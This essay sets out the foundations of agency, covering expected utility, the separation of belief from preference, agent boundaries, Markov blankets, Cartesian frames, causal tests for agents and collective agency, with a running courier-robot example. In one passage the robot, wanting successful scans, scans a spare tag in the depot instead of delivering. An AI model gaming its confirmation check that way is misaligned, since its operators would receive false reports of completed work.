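# Foundations of agency: when an object can be said to have beliefs, goals and a utility function

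## What it means for an object to have beliefs, goals and a utility function

In decision theory, the philosophy of mind and artificial intelligence research, an agent is an object that people describe as choosing its actions because of what it believes and wants. People readily describe humans and dogs this way, and economists extend the description to firms and engineers to robots. The standard mathematical version represents beliefs as probabilities and wants as a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. An object "maximizes expected utility" if it takes the action whose possible outcomes have the highest average utility, weighted by probability.

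Nobody has settled what an object needs in order to count as having beliefs, goals and a utility function. The *Agent* entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, was last updated in 2022 and offers two definitions. Under the stricter definition, an agent has a utility function, forms beliefs about its environment, evaluates the consequences of its options and chooses the best one. Under the looser definition, an agent is anything that an observer can view as sensing its surroundings and acting on them, including a thermostat. One of the entry's editors noted that it might be inconsistent with the site's related entries.

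### A courier robot and two routes

Decision theorists break a choice into acts, states and outcomes. Acts are the options open to the agent, states are the ways the world might be, and an act and a state together determine an outcome.

Suppose a courier robot has to get a parcel across a river. It can take the bridge, which gets the parcel there early if open and not at all if closed, or a detour, which always gets it there on time.

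| | Bridge open (0.7) | Bridge closed (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the bridge | early delivery (1) | no delivery (0) |
| Take the detour | on-time delivery (0.6) | on-time delivery (0.6) |

The numbers in the column headings are credences, or degrees of belief written as probabilities between 0 and 1. They must add up to 1 across all the states. The numbers in the cells are utilities, which measure how much the agent wants each outcome. In the lecture notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, utility covers everything that motivates the agent, from bodily cravings to moral principles. It therefore differs from pleasure, money and welfare. For example, a mother who knowingly accepts hardship for her children's sake may be maximizing her utility while making herself worse off.

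The expected utility of an act *A* is the sum, over the states, of the credence in each state times the utility of the outcome that *A* has there:

EU(*A*) = Cr(S₁) × U(O₁) + … + Cr(Sₙ) × U(Oₙ)

For the robot this comes to:

EU(bridge) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

EU(detour) = 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.6

The robot takes the bridge. ("Expected" is an unlucky word, since nobody should expect to get 0.7. On any one morning the bridge yields either 1 or 0.)

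In a table like this, the outcomes have to include everything the agent cares about, and the states must not depend on the act. Thoma's *Decision Theory* gives a test for outcomes from the philosopher James Joyce. If the agent would strictly prefer an outcome with some circumstance present to the same outcome without it, the description of the outcome is not detailed enough. For example, "early delivery" is not detailed enough if the robot also cares about arriving with a charged battery. Similarly, "bridge open" can't serve as a state if the robot is so heavy that driving up to the bridge might cause the warden to close it, because whether the bridge is open then depends partly on what the robot does.

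An act is what the robot does on one morning. Its policy is a rule that gives its action, or the probability of each possible action, for every history of inputs. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) build policies from decision rules, each of which maps the information available at one decision to an action. "Take the bridge after a dry night and the detour after a wet one" is a policy, and so is "always take the bridge". After a dry night, both produce the same act, so an observer who watches only that morning can't tell which policy the robot has.

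### What a utility function adds to a goal

A goal is a set of outcomes to reach. Suppose the robot's goal is to deliver the parcel, either early or on time. The sensible route is the one most likely to achieve this, which is the detour, because it is certain to succeed and the bridge has only a 0.7 chance. If the goal is early delivery instead, only the bridge can achieve it. In both cases, the goal only separates outcomes that achieve it from those that don't, so it can't represent the ranking of early delivery above on-time delivery and both above no delivery.

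A preference ranking can put early delivery first, on-time delivery second and no delivery last, but it doesn't settle which way the robot at the river should go. *Values*, a page on open problems in the theory of agents, gives the example of an agent that can go left, which changes nothing, or right, which leads to something good or something bad. Knowing the order of the three outcomes isn't enough to decide whether the chance of the good one is worth the risk of the bad one.

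To choose between the routes, the robot needs a measure of how far apart the outcomes are, which a utility function supplies. If on-time delivery has a utility of 0.6, the robot takes the bridge. Raising that utility to 0.8 leaves the ranking of the three outcomes unchanged, but the robot now takes the detour, because its expected utility is 0.8 and the bridge's is 0.7.

The zero and unit of a utility scale are conventions, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. If we multiply all the robot's utilities by 100 and add 20, the bridge scores 90 and the detour 80, so the robot still chooses the bridge. If we instead take the square root of each utility, 0.6 becomes about 0.77 and the robot takes the detour, even though the order of outcomes is unchanged. The robot's choice therefore depends on where on-time delivery sits between early delivery and no delivery. The 0.6 means that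 the robot would be indifferent between on-time delivery for certain and a lottery with a 0.6 chance of early delivery and a 0.4 chance of none.

Early in the twentieth century, economists such as Vilfredo Pareto argued that choices reveal only the order of a person's preferences (tea over coffee, coffee over milk), and that there is no basis for saying how much more the person wants tea. According to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Frank Ramsey saw in 1926 that choices under uncertainty reveal more than an order, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler version of the idea in 1944. The idea works only for agents whose preferences obey certain axioms, and *Values* treats the utility function as an idealization that most real agents will not literally have.

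### What one choice reveals

Suppose an observer sees the robot take the bridge but knows nothing about its credences or utilities. If we again set the utility of early delivery at 1 and of no delivery at 0, the expected utility of the bridge is the robot's credence that the bridge is open, and the expected utility of the detour is the robot's utility for arriving on time.

A credence of 0.7 that the bridge is open and a utility of 0.6 for arriving on time fit what the observer saw. So do a credence of 0.5 and a utility of 0.4. That robot thinks the bridge is as likely to be closed as open, but it values merely arriving on time so little that it takes the bridge anyway, because 0.5 exceeds 0.4. A very confident robot, with a credence of 0.95 and a utility of 0.9, fits as well. The observer can infer from the choice only that the credence exceeds the utility, and half of all possible pairs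 meet that condition. This is a simple case of the general problem of separating belief from preference.

Even the inequality rests on assumptions. The robot may have been indifferent and picked a route at random, in which case the two numbers are equal. It may also have been wrong about its options. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes someone who takes an apple over a banana because she falsely believes the banana is wax, so her choice doesn't show that she likes apples better than real bananas. The observer has also assumed that the robot maximizes expected utility.

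### Three uses of "it maximizes utility"

That last assumption can mean at least three things. Someone who says that the robot maximizes expected utility may be predicting its behavior, making a claim about its inner workings, or setting a standard for judging it.

Taken as a prediction, the sentence means that the robot will use the bridge on mornings when the traffic bulletin puts the chance of an open bridge above 0.6, and the detour when the chance is lower. We can check this against a log of its trips. The prediction would be just as good even if an engineer had written the rule by hand and the code contained no utilities. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that the principle of maximizing expected utility concerns which act an agent chooses, not the process that leads to the choice.

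The claim about inner workings is stronger. It is that the robot has one internal state that functions as a credence and another that functions as a utility, and that together they produce the choice. This is false of the robot with the hand-typed rule, although the prediction is true. The robot doesn't have to store numerals for the claim to hold, but some fact about it has to make 0.7 the right number and 0.4 a wrong one. Mathematics alone can't establish that fact. Some theorems derive probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* concede that the derived numbers need not be the agent's actual beliefs and desires. The same note still leans toward the view that they are, as the best explanation of why the preferences fit so well. That is a reasonable inference about a person, about whom we know a great deal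 else, but when we can open a robot's code, reading it is a much better way to find out.

Taken as a standard, the sentence states what the robot ought to do given its credences and utilities. If it has 0.7 and 0.6 and takes the detour, the prediction was wrong, but the standard still holds and the robot has failed to meet it. The standard depends on the agent's information. In a well-known puzzle, ten miners are trapped in one of two shafts, and a rescuer has enough sandbags to block only one. If she blocks the right shaft, all ten live. If she blocks the wrong one, all ten drown, and if she blocks neither, one dies. In one sense she should block the shaft the miners are in, but she doesn't know which it is, and the theory is about what to do without knowing. Similarly, a robot that arrives to find the bridge closed was unlucky, but its choice was still rational. A good standard also need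 not be a good method for making decisions. Thoma observes that agents who are bad at working out expected utilities may do better by that standard if they use a rule of thumb.

Researchers disagree about whether the standard needs the claim about inner workings. If utility is a real quantity, such as the strength of a desire, an agent can have a utility function and fail to maximize it. If a utility function is only a summary of preferences, an agent has one only when its preferences are consistent, and it then maximizes that function automatically. As Thoma explains, the advice to maximize utility then amounts to the advice to have consistent preferences. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, reports that philosophers typically treat credences and utilities as psychologically real and economists typically do not. He prefers the philosophers' reading for describing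 agents but thinks that normative work needs the economists' reading. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, agrees with the economists more than Okasha does. She argues that even someone who wants to explain behavior in the ordinary way, by what a person believed and wanted, should read the preferences in the theory as facts about choice.

### A thermostat and a falling stone

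*Agents*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents*, counts even the wind and gravity as agents because they act in an environment, but reserves the word "purposive" for agents with preferences. It treats purposiveness as a modeling assumption, so the same dog might count as purposive for one application and not for another. A thermostat has preferences embedded in it, such as keeping the room pleasant, though it arguably doesn't know that it has them.

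One can likewise describe a falling stone as wanting to be as low as possible and believing that straight down is the way. The description never fails, but it predicts nothing beyond what the law of gravity already predicts. A decision table for the stone would have one row, while the thermostat's would have two, heater on and heater off. The thermostat also has a reading that one might call a belief and a set point that one might call a want.

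Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions came to have different effects. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe stops the water optimally, but it fails this test because it would not change if the pipe were wider. The thermostat also fails, because it would go on switching the heater on in the cold even if the heater had been rewired to cool the room. But the thermostat together with the process that created it passes, since its designers would have built it differently had they known what the heater would do. The courier robot passes on its own only if it can still learn, for example, that the detour now ends at a washed-out ford. If the factory fixed its policy for good, it fails on its own, as the thermostat does.

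In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) doubt that any such test is enough by itself. They argue that before anyone can say whether a thermostat is an agent, someone must decide where its boundary is, which causal variables to use in asking whether it is the source of its own actions, what counts as really pursuing a goal, and which changes in its behavior count as adapting. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be described as having the goal of 20 degrees. They call these choices arbitrary, but their argument shows only that someone has to make them. Some choices may still be better than others, and Abel and colleagues suggest selecting among them by how well they predict or explain.

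### The decisions that come before optimization

Optimization is the movement of a system toward outcomes that rank high in some ordering. To ask what the courier robot optimizes is to assume answers to several earlier questions, and their order matters. Thoma describes an agent whose preferences run in a circle, with *b* above *a*, *c* above *b*, and *a* above *c*. Split *a* into two different outcomes and the circle is gone. So there is no telling whether preferences are consistent until someone has fixed what they are preferences between. The decisions, in order, are these:

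1. Where the robot ends and its environment begins. If a dispatch server picks the route, the agent may be the server, or the server and the robot together.
2. What its beliefs and preferences are about, which might be parcels on doorsteps or only the sensor signals that usually go with them.
3. Whether its preferences are consistent enough for any utility function to represent them.
4. What its utilities and probabilities are, and what evidence would tell 0.7 and 0.6 from 0.5 and 0.4.
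5. Whether its beliefs and desires are different kinds of state at all.
6. Which descriptions to throw out because they would fit any behavior, as the stone's did. The intentional stance, Daniel Dennett's name for predicting an object by treating it as a rational believer and desirer, comes in here.

Once these are settled, one can try to measure how strongly the robot steers toward the outcomes it ranks high. The remaining steps are to determine what must be inside the robot for the description to be true of it, and to account for its limited computing power and the fact that it is part of the world it models.

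## Deciding where the agent ends and its environment begins

An agent has beliefs about a world outside it and pursues its goals by acting on that world. So before we can say what the courier robot believes or wants, we have to mark off an object with inputs, through which the world affects it, and outputs, through which it affects the world. The choice of boundary can change which beliefs the object has.

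Suppose a lamp at the depot is meant to show green when a bridge is open and red when it is closed, and is right 90% of the time in either case. If the bridge is open on 70% of mornings, then it is open and the lamp is green on 63% of mornings, and the lamp is green on 66% of mornings overall. A robot that starts with a credence of 0.7 that the bridge is open and sees green should raise that credence to 0.63 ÷ 0.66, or about 0.95. Now suppose a dispatch server reads the lamp and does this calculation instead, then sends the robot one of two commands, "bridge" or "detour". The server sends "bridge" whenever its credence exceeds 0.6, so the robot gets the same command at 0.95 as at 0.65, and nothing inside the robot differs between the two cases. The credence of 0.95 therefore belongs to the server, or to the server and the robot together, but not to the robot alone.

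### Stipulating the interface

The simplest solution is to declare what the inputs and outputs are. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) starts from a machine with internal states. Each input moves the machine to a new state, possibly with some randomness, and the current state fixes the output. An interpreter then assigns credences to each internal state. The assignment is consistent only if every input moves the machine to a state with the credences that Bayes' rule prescribes. For example, if one state of the robot stands for a credence of 0.7, the state it enters on seeing a green lamp must stand for 0.95. If the machine's outputs are also the best actions given those credences and some goal, Biehl and Virgo call the machine together with its interpretation an agent.

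This test depends only on the machine, so the agent's beliefs can be consistent and still be false. But someone must specify the machine before applying the test. Biehl and Virgo acknowledge that separating a candidate system from the rest of the universe is a further question, which they set aside.

Engineers can often answer that question by reading the robot's specification, which lists its sensors and motors. Software is harder. Abel and colleagues cite an example from Jiang, in which a learning program processes its observations with a neural network. One can put the whole network inside the agent, along with the random number generator it uses, or only the last few layers, in which case the earlier layers belong to the environment. Quantities such as the optimal policy can change with the choice. (The same question arises for language models, which Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New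 Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, treats as components of agents rather than as agents.)

### Markov blankets

Some researchers hope to read the boundary off the statistics of the system instead. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates two other sets, the internal and the external variables. Once we know the values of the blanket variables, the internal variables tell us nothing more about the external ones, and vice versa:

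P(internal, external | blanket) = P(internal | blanket) × P(external | blanket)

Suppose the robot reads the lamp itself, stores the color in memory, misreads it one time in twenty, and picks its route from what it has stored. If an observer knows nothing else and finds "green" in the robot's memory, the chance that the bridge is open rises from 0.7 to about 0.93. But if the observer has already seen that the lamp is green, the chance is 0.95 whatever the memory contains. The memory also affects the parcel only through the route. The lamp and the route therefore form a blanket that separates the robot's memory from the bridge and the parcel. The lamp serves as a sensor and the route as an action.

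The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues made Markov blankets central to the free energy principle, an account of living systems. According to *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, by Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, the principle assumes that living systems maintain their exchanges with the environment by minimizing a quantity called variational free energy. Its proponents use blankets to say where an organism, or a mind, ends.

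Bruineberg and colleagues object that this use conflates two kinds of blanket. A "Pearl blanket", named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is a feature of a statistical model that helps with inference. A "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a real boundary in the world. Pearl blankets have good empirical support but justify few philosophical conclusions. Friston blankets could justify more, but only with strong theoretical assumptions. In a summary of the paper, its co-author Baltieri (2021) says that metaphysical conclusions from blankets need extra metaphysical premises.

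The robot shows why. If we add its camera image to the model, between the lamp and the memory, the image and the route form a blanket, and so do the lamp and the route, with the image counted as internal. Both blankets are correct, but the first has its sensor inside the robot's casing and the second has it on the wall of the depot. Things that nobody would call agents also have blankets. In a network of causes and effects, every variable has a blanket made up of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. The blanket of the river's level consists of the rain upstream, the state of the bridge and anything else that closes the bridge.

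In a reply, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept that it is dangerous to draw conclusions about the world from a modeling tool. But they argue for a continuum, rather than a sharp division, between treating a blanket as a tool and treating it as real. This seems right, because a blanket that still separates the variables after experimenters have disturbed the system in many ways is better evidence of a physical boundary than one fitted to a single set of data. But the blankets at the lamp and at the camera would both still separate the variables after those experiments, so treating blankets as more real doesn't help us choose between them. Another commentary, *There is no "inference within a model"*, argues that neither kind of blanket can settle whether the mind extends beyond the head.

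### Cartesian frames

Instead of looking for the one true boundary, we can write down several and work out how they are related. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, the post that opened a series on the subject, complains that traditional models take "agent" and "environment" as given and assume a single way of dividing the world into variables. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, set out the alternative. A Cartesian frame over a set of possible worlds *W* consists of a set *A* of options for the agent, a set *E* of options for the environment, and a function that takes each pair of options to a world in *W*. It is a decision table without the probabilities and utilities. The courier robot's frame is:

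| | Bridge open | Bridge closed |
|---|---|---|
| Take the bridge | early | none |
| Take the detour | on time | on time |

Garrabrant (2020), in slides also called *Cartesian Frames*, uses the rows to define what an agent can do. An agent can ensure a set of worlds if some row lies entirely inside the set, and can prevent it if some row lies entirely outside. It controls the set if it can do both. The robot can ensure that the parcel arrives by taking the detour, but it can't ensure that the parcel arrives early. It also can't ensure that the parcel fails to arrive, since the bridge might be open. It controls whether the delivery is exactly on time, because taking the detour guarantees this and taking the bridge rules it out.

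Garrabrant also defines observation in terms of the agent's options. An agent observes something if it can carry out every policy conditional on it. A robot that could see the bridge from the depot would have an extra row, "bridge if open, otherwise detour", with the entries "early" and "on time".

Now suppose that it is a swing bridge, and that a human dispatcher decides each morning whether to book a crossing. If she books, the bridge is open, and if she doesn't, it is closed. In the robot's frame, her decision is part of the environment. We can redraw the frame with robot and dispatcher as one agent by moving her options across the line, an operation that Garrabrant and colleagues call internalizing. The joint agent has four options, one for each combination of a route and a booking decision, and the environment has nothing left to decide. The three ways of drawing the line give different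 answers about what the agent can ensure:

| Agent | Early delivery | On-time delivery | Delivery of either kind | No delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | no | yes | yes | no |
| Dispatcher | no | no | yes | no |
| Robot and dispatcher | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Neither the robot nor the dispatcher can guarantee early delivery alone, but together they can. If storms can also close the bridge, the pair can no longer guarantee early delivery, because the weather remains part of the joint agent's environment. The pair can still guarantee that nothing arrives, by sending the robot to a bridge that the dispatcher hasn't booked.

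In this framework, the robot is a subagent of the pair, as a player is a subagent of a team. A robot that has committed never to take the bridge is a subagent of the uncommitted robot in a different way, since it faces the same environment with fewer options. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that these two relations account for every case, because we can always get from the larger agent to the subagent by first removing options and then moving some of the remaining choices into the environment.

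What the robot controls depends on the level of detail in our description as well as on the boundary. It controls whether the delivery is exactly on time. But if we merge "early" and "on time" into a single outcome, "delivered", the robot can ensure that outcome but can't prevent it, so it controls nothing in this coarser description.

The framework doesn't determine which frame to use. If we swap the rows and columns of the original table, we get an equally good frame in which the bridge is the agent, its options are "open" and "closed", and the robot is its environment. The framework assumes that the agent can choose freely among its options, so we can't use it to find out whether the bridge chooses anything.

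### Finding agents by experiment

Kenton and colleagues turn their test, whether a system would change its policy if its actions had different effects, into an experimental procedure. They illustrate it with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses left, the chance is 0.3.

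The experimenter now changes one of these probabilities and gives the mouse enough trials to learn about the change. If the cheese is on the right with a probability of only 0.1, the chances of reaching it by heading left and by heading right swap, so the mouse should start heading left. It should also switch to heading left if, instead, the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way. The choice of direction counts as a decision because the mouse's rule for choosing changes when the consequences of its choice change.

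A second round of experiments distinguishes the mouse's goal from its means of reaching it. If the experimenter hands out cheese regardless of where the mouse ends up, the mouse has no reason to adapt to changes in the ice, so its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese. The experimenter also checks that the mouse stops responding to the location of the cheese once its choice of direction has no effects. If it kept responding, it wouldn't have been doing so for the sake of the consequences.

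This procedure works better than a stipulated interface for the robot that takes commands from a server. Suppose the bridge's chance of being open falls from 0.7 to 0.1, and the server learns of the change. Even a green lamp now raises the server's credence that the bridge is open only to 0.5, so the server sends "detour" every morning. The robot's rule, "go where the command says", stays the same. So the server is an agent with respect to the bridge, and the robot isn't. The robot may still be a second agent if it would learn to reverse its response when the server began to swap the two commands.

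Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the correct diagram of decisions and utilities, but the proof relies on demanding assumptions. Every agent must respond optimally to every change, the experimenter must be able to alter how each variable depends on its causes, and no two agents can share a utility function. If a human and a robot assistant both pursue the human's preferences, for example, the procedure wrongly assigns all their decisions to one agent.

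Kenton and colleagues point out that the results also depend on which variables the experimenter includes. If the diagram contains the robot's position but not the parcel's delivery, the procedure labels the position as what the robot wants. If the diagram leaves out the server's choice of route, the procedure can label the robot's movements as decisions.

### Is agency relative to a frame?

Abel and colleagues build on this last point. They say that someone must make four choices before calling anything an agent, and they call these choices together a reference frame. The choices correspond to four conditions from earlier work by Barandiaran and colleagues: having a boundary, being the source of one's actions, having a goal, and adapting to that goal. The argument is philosophical, and they acknowledge that they have neither a formal definition of a reference frame nor a proof.

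Much of the argument by Abel and colleagues shows only that descriptions need a choice of variables. To show that the boundary is also a choice, they repeat an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a person's stick may count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. But a person and a person with a stick are different objects, so we should expect them to have different abilities, just as a car with a trailer weighs more than the car alone. Abel and colleagues anticipate this reply and say that their case doesn't depend on boundaries alone.

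On the source of action, they contrast a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over with a bird that flaps its wings. They then rely on Kenton and colleagues' admission that what counts as the source depends on the variables in the causal model. But any causal claim based on such a model depends on its variables, including claims about why bridges collapse, so this dependence may be no more of a problem for agency than for causation.

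The argument about adaptation relies on two meanings of the word. A robot might take the bridge when a lamp is green and the detour when it is red. It adapts in the sense that its route changes with the lamp, but not in the sense that its rule changes. Anyone who says which kind of change they mean can check whether it occurs.

The argument is stronger for goals. We could agree on the boundary, the variables and everything the robot would do in every situation, and still disagree about whether it has a goal, because some utility functions (a constant one, for example) fit any behavior. To exclude them we need a further principle, such as a preference for simple or predictive explanations, which no list of variables provides. Agency therefore depends on more than a choice of variables. The further principle need not be arbitrary, since scientists need similar ones to choose between theories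 that fit the same data.

In physics, speed is relative to a frame of reference, but physicists have exact rules for converting a speed in one frame into a speed in another, and some quantities are the same in every frame. The claim that agency is frame-dependent lacks such rules. It gives people a reason to state their assumptions, but they can't use it to determine whether two descriptions of the same system are compatible.

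### When a group is one agent

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, give a rule of this sort for cases where one description contains several agents and another contains only one. The simpler description must correctly predict what the group does, including after an intervention. Their test translates both the detailed variables and the detailed interventions into simple ones. We can intervene on the individuals, see what happens and translate the result, or we can translate the intervention first and let the one-agent model predict the result. The simple model is a valid abstraction if both routes always give the same probabilities. The group is a collective agent if, in that model, its behavior is also a rational response to some utility function.

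Suppose that the fee for booking the bridge lowers utility by 0.3 on the robot's scale. A single agent would book the bridge and take it, because 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, which is more than the detour's 0.6. If the fee rose to 0.5, a single agent would stop booking and take the detour. Now suppose that at the higher fee the dispatcher stops booking to protect her budget, but the robot, which knows nothing about the fee, still drives to the bridge, so the parcel doesn't arrive. Each of them may have acted sensibly given what they knew and wanted, but no single agent that knew about the booking and preferred delivery to non-delivery would have done this. The one-agent description fits the pair's behavior at the old fee but not at the new one, so an observer who had only watched them at the old fee could easily have been misled.

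Jørgensen and colleagues use their rule to settle a puzzle that Kenton and colleagues had left open. In a common design for learning programs, an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor's goal is a high rating from the critic, and the critic's goal is accurate prediction. Neither has reward as its goal, yet the whole program seems to. Kenton and colleagues had suggested that the program could also be drawn as a single agent that seeks reward, but gave no argument for it. Jørgensen and colleagues prove, for a one-step version, that the single-agent drawing is a valid abstraction of the two-agent one, so the two descriptions are compatible.

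They also prove a result in the other direction. If none of the parts ever changes its policy in response to anything, and the group-level description doesn't treat different inputs to the group's decision as the same, then the group isn't an agent either, except in the trivial sense in which everything is. For example, if the factory permanently fixed each robot's policy, describing the robots as a fleet in this way can't make them an adaptive agent.

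Most real groups will fit the one-agent description only roughly. To measure how well it fits, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who vote on how much their country will pollute. Each citizen gains from their own country's pollution and loses from the world total. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent with its own utility function. They compared the errors with those of a baseline that predicts no change in pollution.

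| Voting rule | Error of the one-agent model | Error of the baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (voters pay for the cost their vote imposes on others) | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median (the middle preference wins) | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator (one citizen, drawn by lot, decides) | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

With the first two rules, a country behaves much like a single agent, but with the random dictator, treating it as one scores worse than assuming that nothing has changed. The low score doesn't prove that such a country lacks collective agency. The researchers assumed a particular form for the countries' utility functions and trained a neural network to translate the interventions, and either step could have failed. They present the simulation as a proof of concept.

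The approach is deliberately behavioral, and many philosophers require more than behavior. Jørgensen and colleagues contrast it with the account of Christian List and Philip Pettit, for whom a group is an agent when it has states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and a capacity to process both. A market might pass the behavioral test without having any such states, if its prices and quantities moved as though one agent had chosen them. That is enough for someone who only wants to predict prices, but someone who claims that the market's inner workings include a belief that a shortage is coming also has to find the state that carries the belief.

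## Deciding what beliefs and preferences are about

Once we have fixed the boundary of an agent, we still have to decide what its beliefs and preferences are about. Suppose the courier robot confirms each delivery by scanning a tag on the customer's door. One observer says it wants the parcel on the doorstep, and another says it wants a successful scan. The two descriptions predict the same behavior until somebody leaves a spare tag in the depot. A robot that wants successful scans will then scan the spare tag without leaving the depot.

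A more abstract choice is what kind of thing an agent ranks. The three classical answers in decision theory are lotteries, acts and propositions. Each comes with a theorem that derives a utility function from the agent's ranking, but only if the ranking covers a very large collection of objects. This collection sometimes includes things that no agent could choose.

### Lotteries and acts

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's agent ranks lotteries, which yield outcomes with stated chances. For the robot, taking the bridge is a lottery with a 0.7 chance of early delivery and a 0.3 chance of no delivery, and taking the detour is a lottery that yields on-time delivery for certain. The agent must rank every possible lottery over the outcomes, including lotteries whose prizes are other lotteries.

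This suits a casino, where the rules of the game fix the chances. At the river, nobody gives the robot the number 0.7. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the example of a mountaineer who has good weather statistics but must still judge whether they apply to the day of her climb. A theory that starts from given chances leaves out that judgment, so it can describe what the robot wants but not what it believes.

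Leonard Savage's theory of 1954 replaces chances with states of the world. Savage's agent ranks acts, and an act is any function that assigns an outcome to each state. With two states and three outcomes, there are nine such functions. Here are five of them:

| Act | Bridge open | Bridge closed | Can the robot do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the bridge | early | none | yes |
| Take the detour | on time | on time | yes |
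| Stay at the depot | none | none | yes |
| "Early regardless" | early | early | no |
| "Early only if closed" | none | early | no |

The detour, staying at the depot and "early regardless" are constant acts, which give the same outcome in every state. Savage needs a constant act for every outcome because he defines preferences between outcomes as preferences between constant acts. The robot prefers early to on-time delivery if it ranks "early regardless" above the detour. But a parcel can arrive early only by the bridge, so "early regardless" would require the robot to cross the bridge even when it is closed.

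Savage's method for finding out what the robot believes has the same problem. If the robot prefers winning a prize when the bridge is open to winning it when the bridge is closed, it thinks "open" is more likely. When the prize is early delivery, the robot has to compare "take the bridge" with "early only if closed", and the second is also something it can't do.

These acts are physically impossible, but others are contradictory. Savage requires that the ranking of outcomes not depend on the state. An agent breaks this rule if it likes lemonade better on hot days than on cold ones. The usual solution is to write the weather into the outcome, as in "lemonade in hot weather". But Savage also requires the agent to rank every assignment of outcomes to states, including one that yields "lemonade in hot weather" when the weather is cold. Adding more detail to the outcomes creates more of these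 contradictory acts.

Some theorists think that an agent can have preferences about such acts anyway. Others have developed theories that need fewer of them. *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* (Gaifman and Liu, 2018) shows that two constant acts are enough if the agent isn't indifferent between them and the theory assigns utilities only to gambles with finitely many outcomes. The robot has two, since it can take the detour or stay at the depot.

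Another difficulty is that the states must be independent of the acts. An observer who draws up the table must therefore already know which states the agent regards as independent, but this is one of the agent's beliefs, which the observer is trying to infer from its preferences.

The other difficulty concerns outcomes, which Savage treats as having a value that doesn't depend on what the agent believes. One of his examples is a refreshing swim with friends. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, replies that a swimmer might get cramp and drown. How much someone wants the swim therefore depends on how likely she thinks this is. The value of early delivery also depends on the agent's beliefs, because a thief might take the parcel from the doorstep.

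### Propositions

In Richard Jeffrey's theory, an agent's beliefs and desires are both about propositions, such as "the parcel arrives early" or "it rains tomorrow". We can think of a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. The agent ranks propositions by preference, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the theory's axioms. Acts are propositions too, and "I take the bridge" differs from "it rains tomorrow" only in that the agent can make it true.

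Jeffrey's central rule gives the desirability of a disjunction. If *A* and *B* can't both be true, then

U(*A* or *B*) = [P(*A*) × U(*A*) + P(*B*) × U(*B*)] ÷ [P(*A*) + P(*B*)]

The desirability of "*A* or *B*" is thus the average of the desirabilities of *A* and *B*, weighted by how likely each is, so it can't be higher than both or lower than both.

Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely to take either route. (Philosophers dispute whether agents should have credences about their own acts.) Its credence in early delivery is then 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, and its credence in on-time delivery is 0.5. "The parcel arrives" is true if either of these happens, so its desirability is

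(0.35 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.35 + 0.5) = 0.65 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 0.76

If the robot becomes 80% confident that it will take the detour, the answer falls to about 0.66. The robot wants early and on-time delivery exactly as much as before, but "the parcel arrives" is now worse news because the parcel is less likely to be early.

The same rule applies to acts. "I take the bridge" is true if the robot takes the bridge and it is either open (probability 0.35) or closed (probability 0.15). Its desirability is 0.35 ÷ 0.5 = 0.7, as in the original table.

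This theory has no final outcomes, because Bolker's axioms require that every proposition divide into more specific ones. For example, "I swim" divides into swimming with a cramp and swimming without one. The robot's utility of 1 for early delivery is therefore an average over cases where thieves take the parcel and cases where they don't.

Jeffrey's theory also does not need impossible acts. As Broome explains, Savage builds gambles by attaching any outcome to any state, so one gamble might give fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads. To rank that gamble, someone has to imagine a world in which coins control the weather. Jeffrey's agent keeps its actual beliefs about what causes what, and ranks only propositions that it thinks might be true. As a result, the ranking determines the agent's probabilities less precisely, because several different sets of probabilities can fit the same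 ranking.

A more serious worry is that desirability in Jeffrey's sense may be a poor guide to action. Broome discusses a case in which you and your twin must each act nice or nasty without communicating. You each get 5 if you both act nice and 1 if you both act nasty. If only one of you acts nasty, that one gets 7 and the other gets 0. You think so alike that you will probably do the same thing, say with probability 0.9. Jeffrey's rule then gives acting nice a desirability of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5, and acting nasty 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. But your choice has no effect on your twin's, and whatever she does, you get more by acting nasty.

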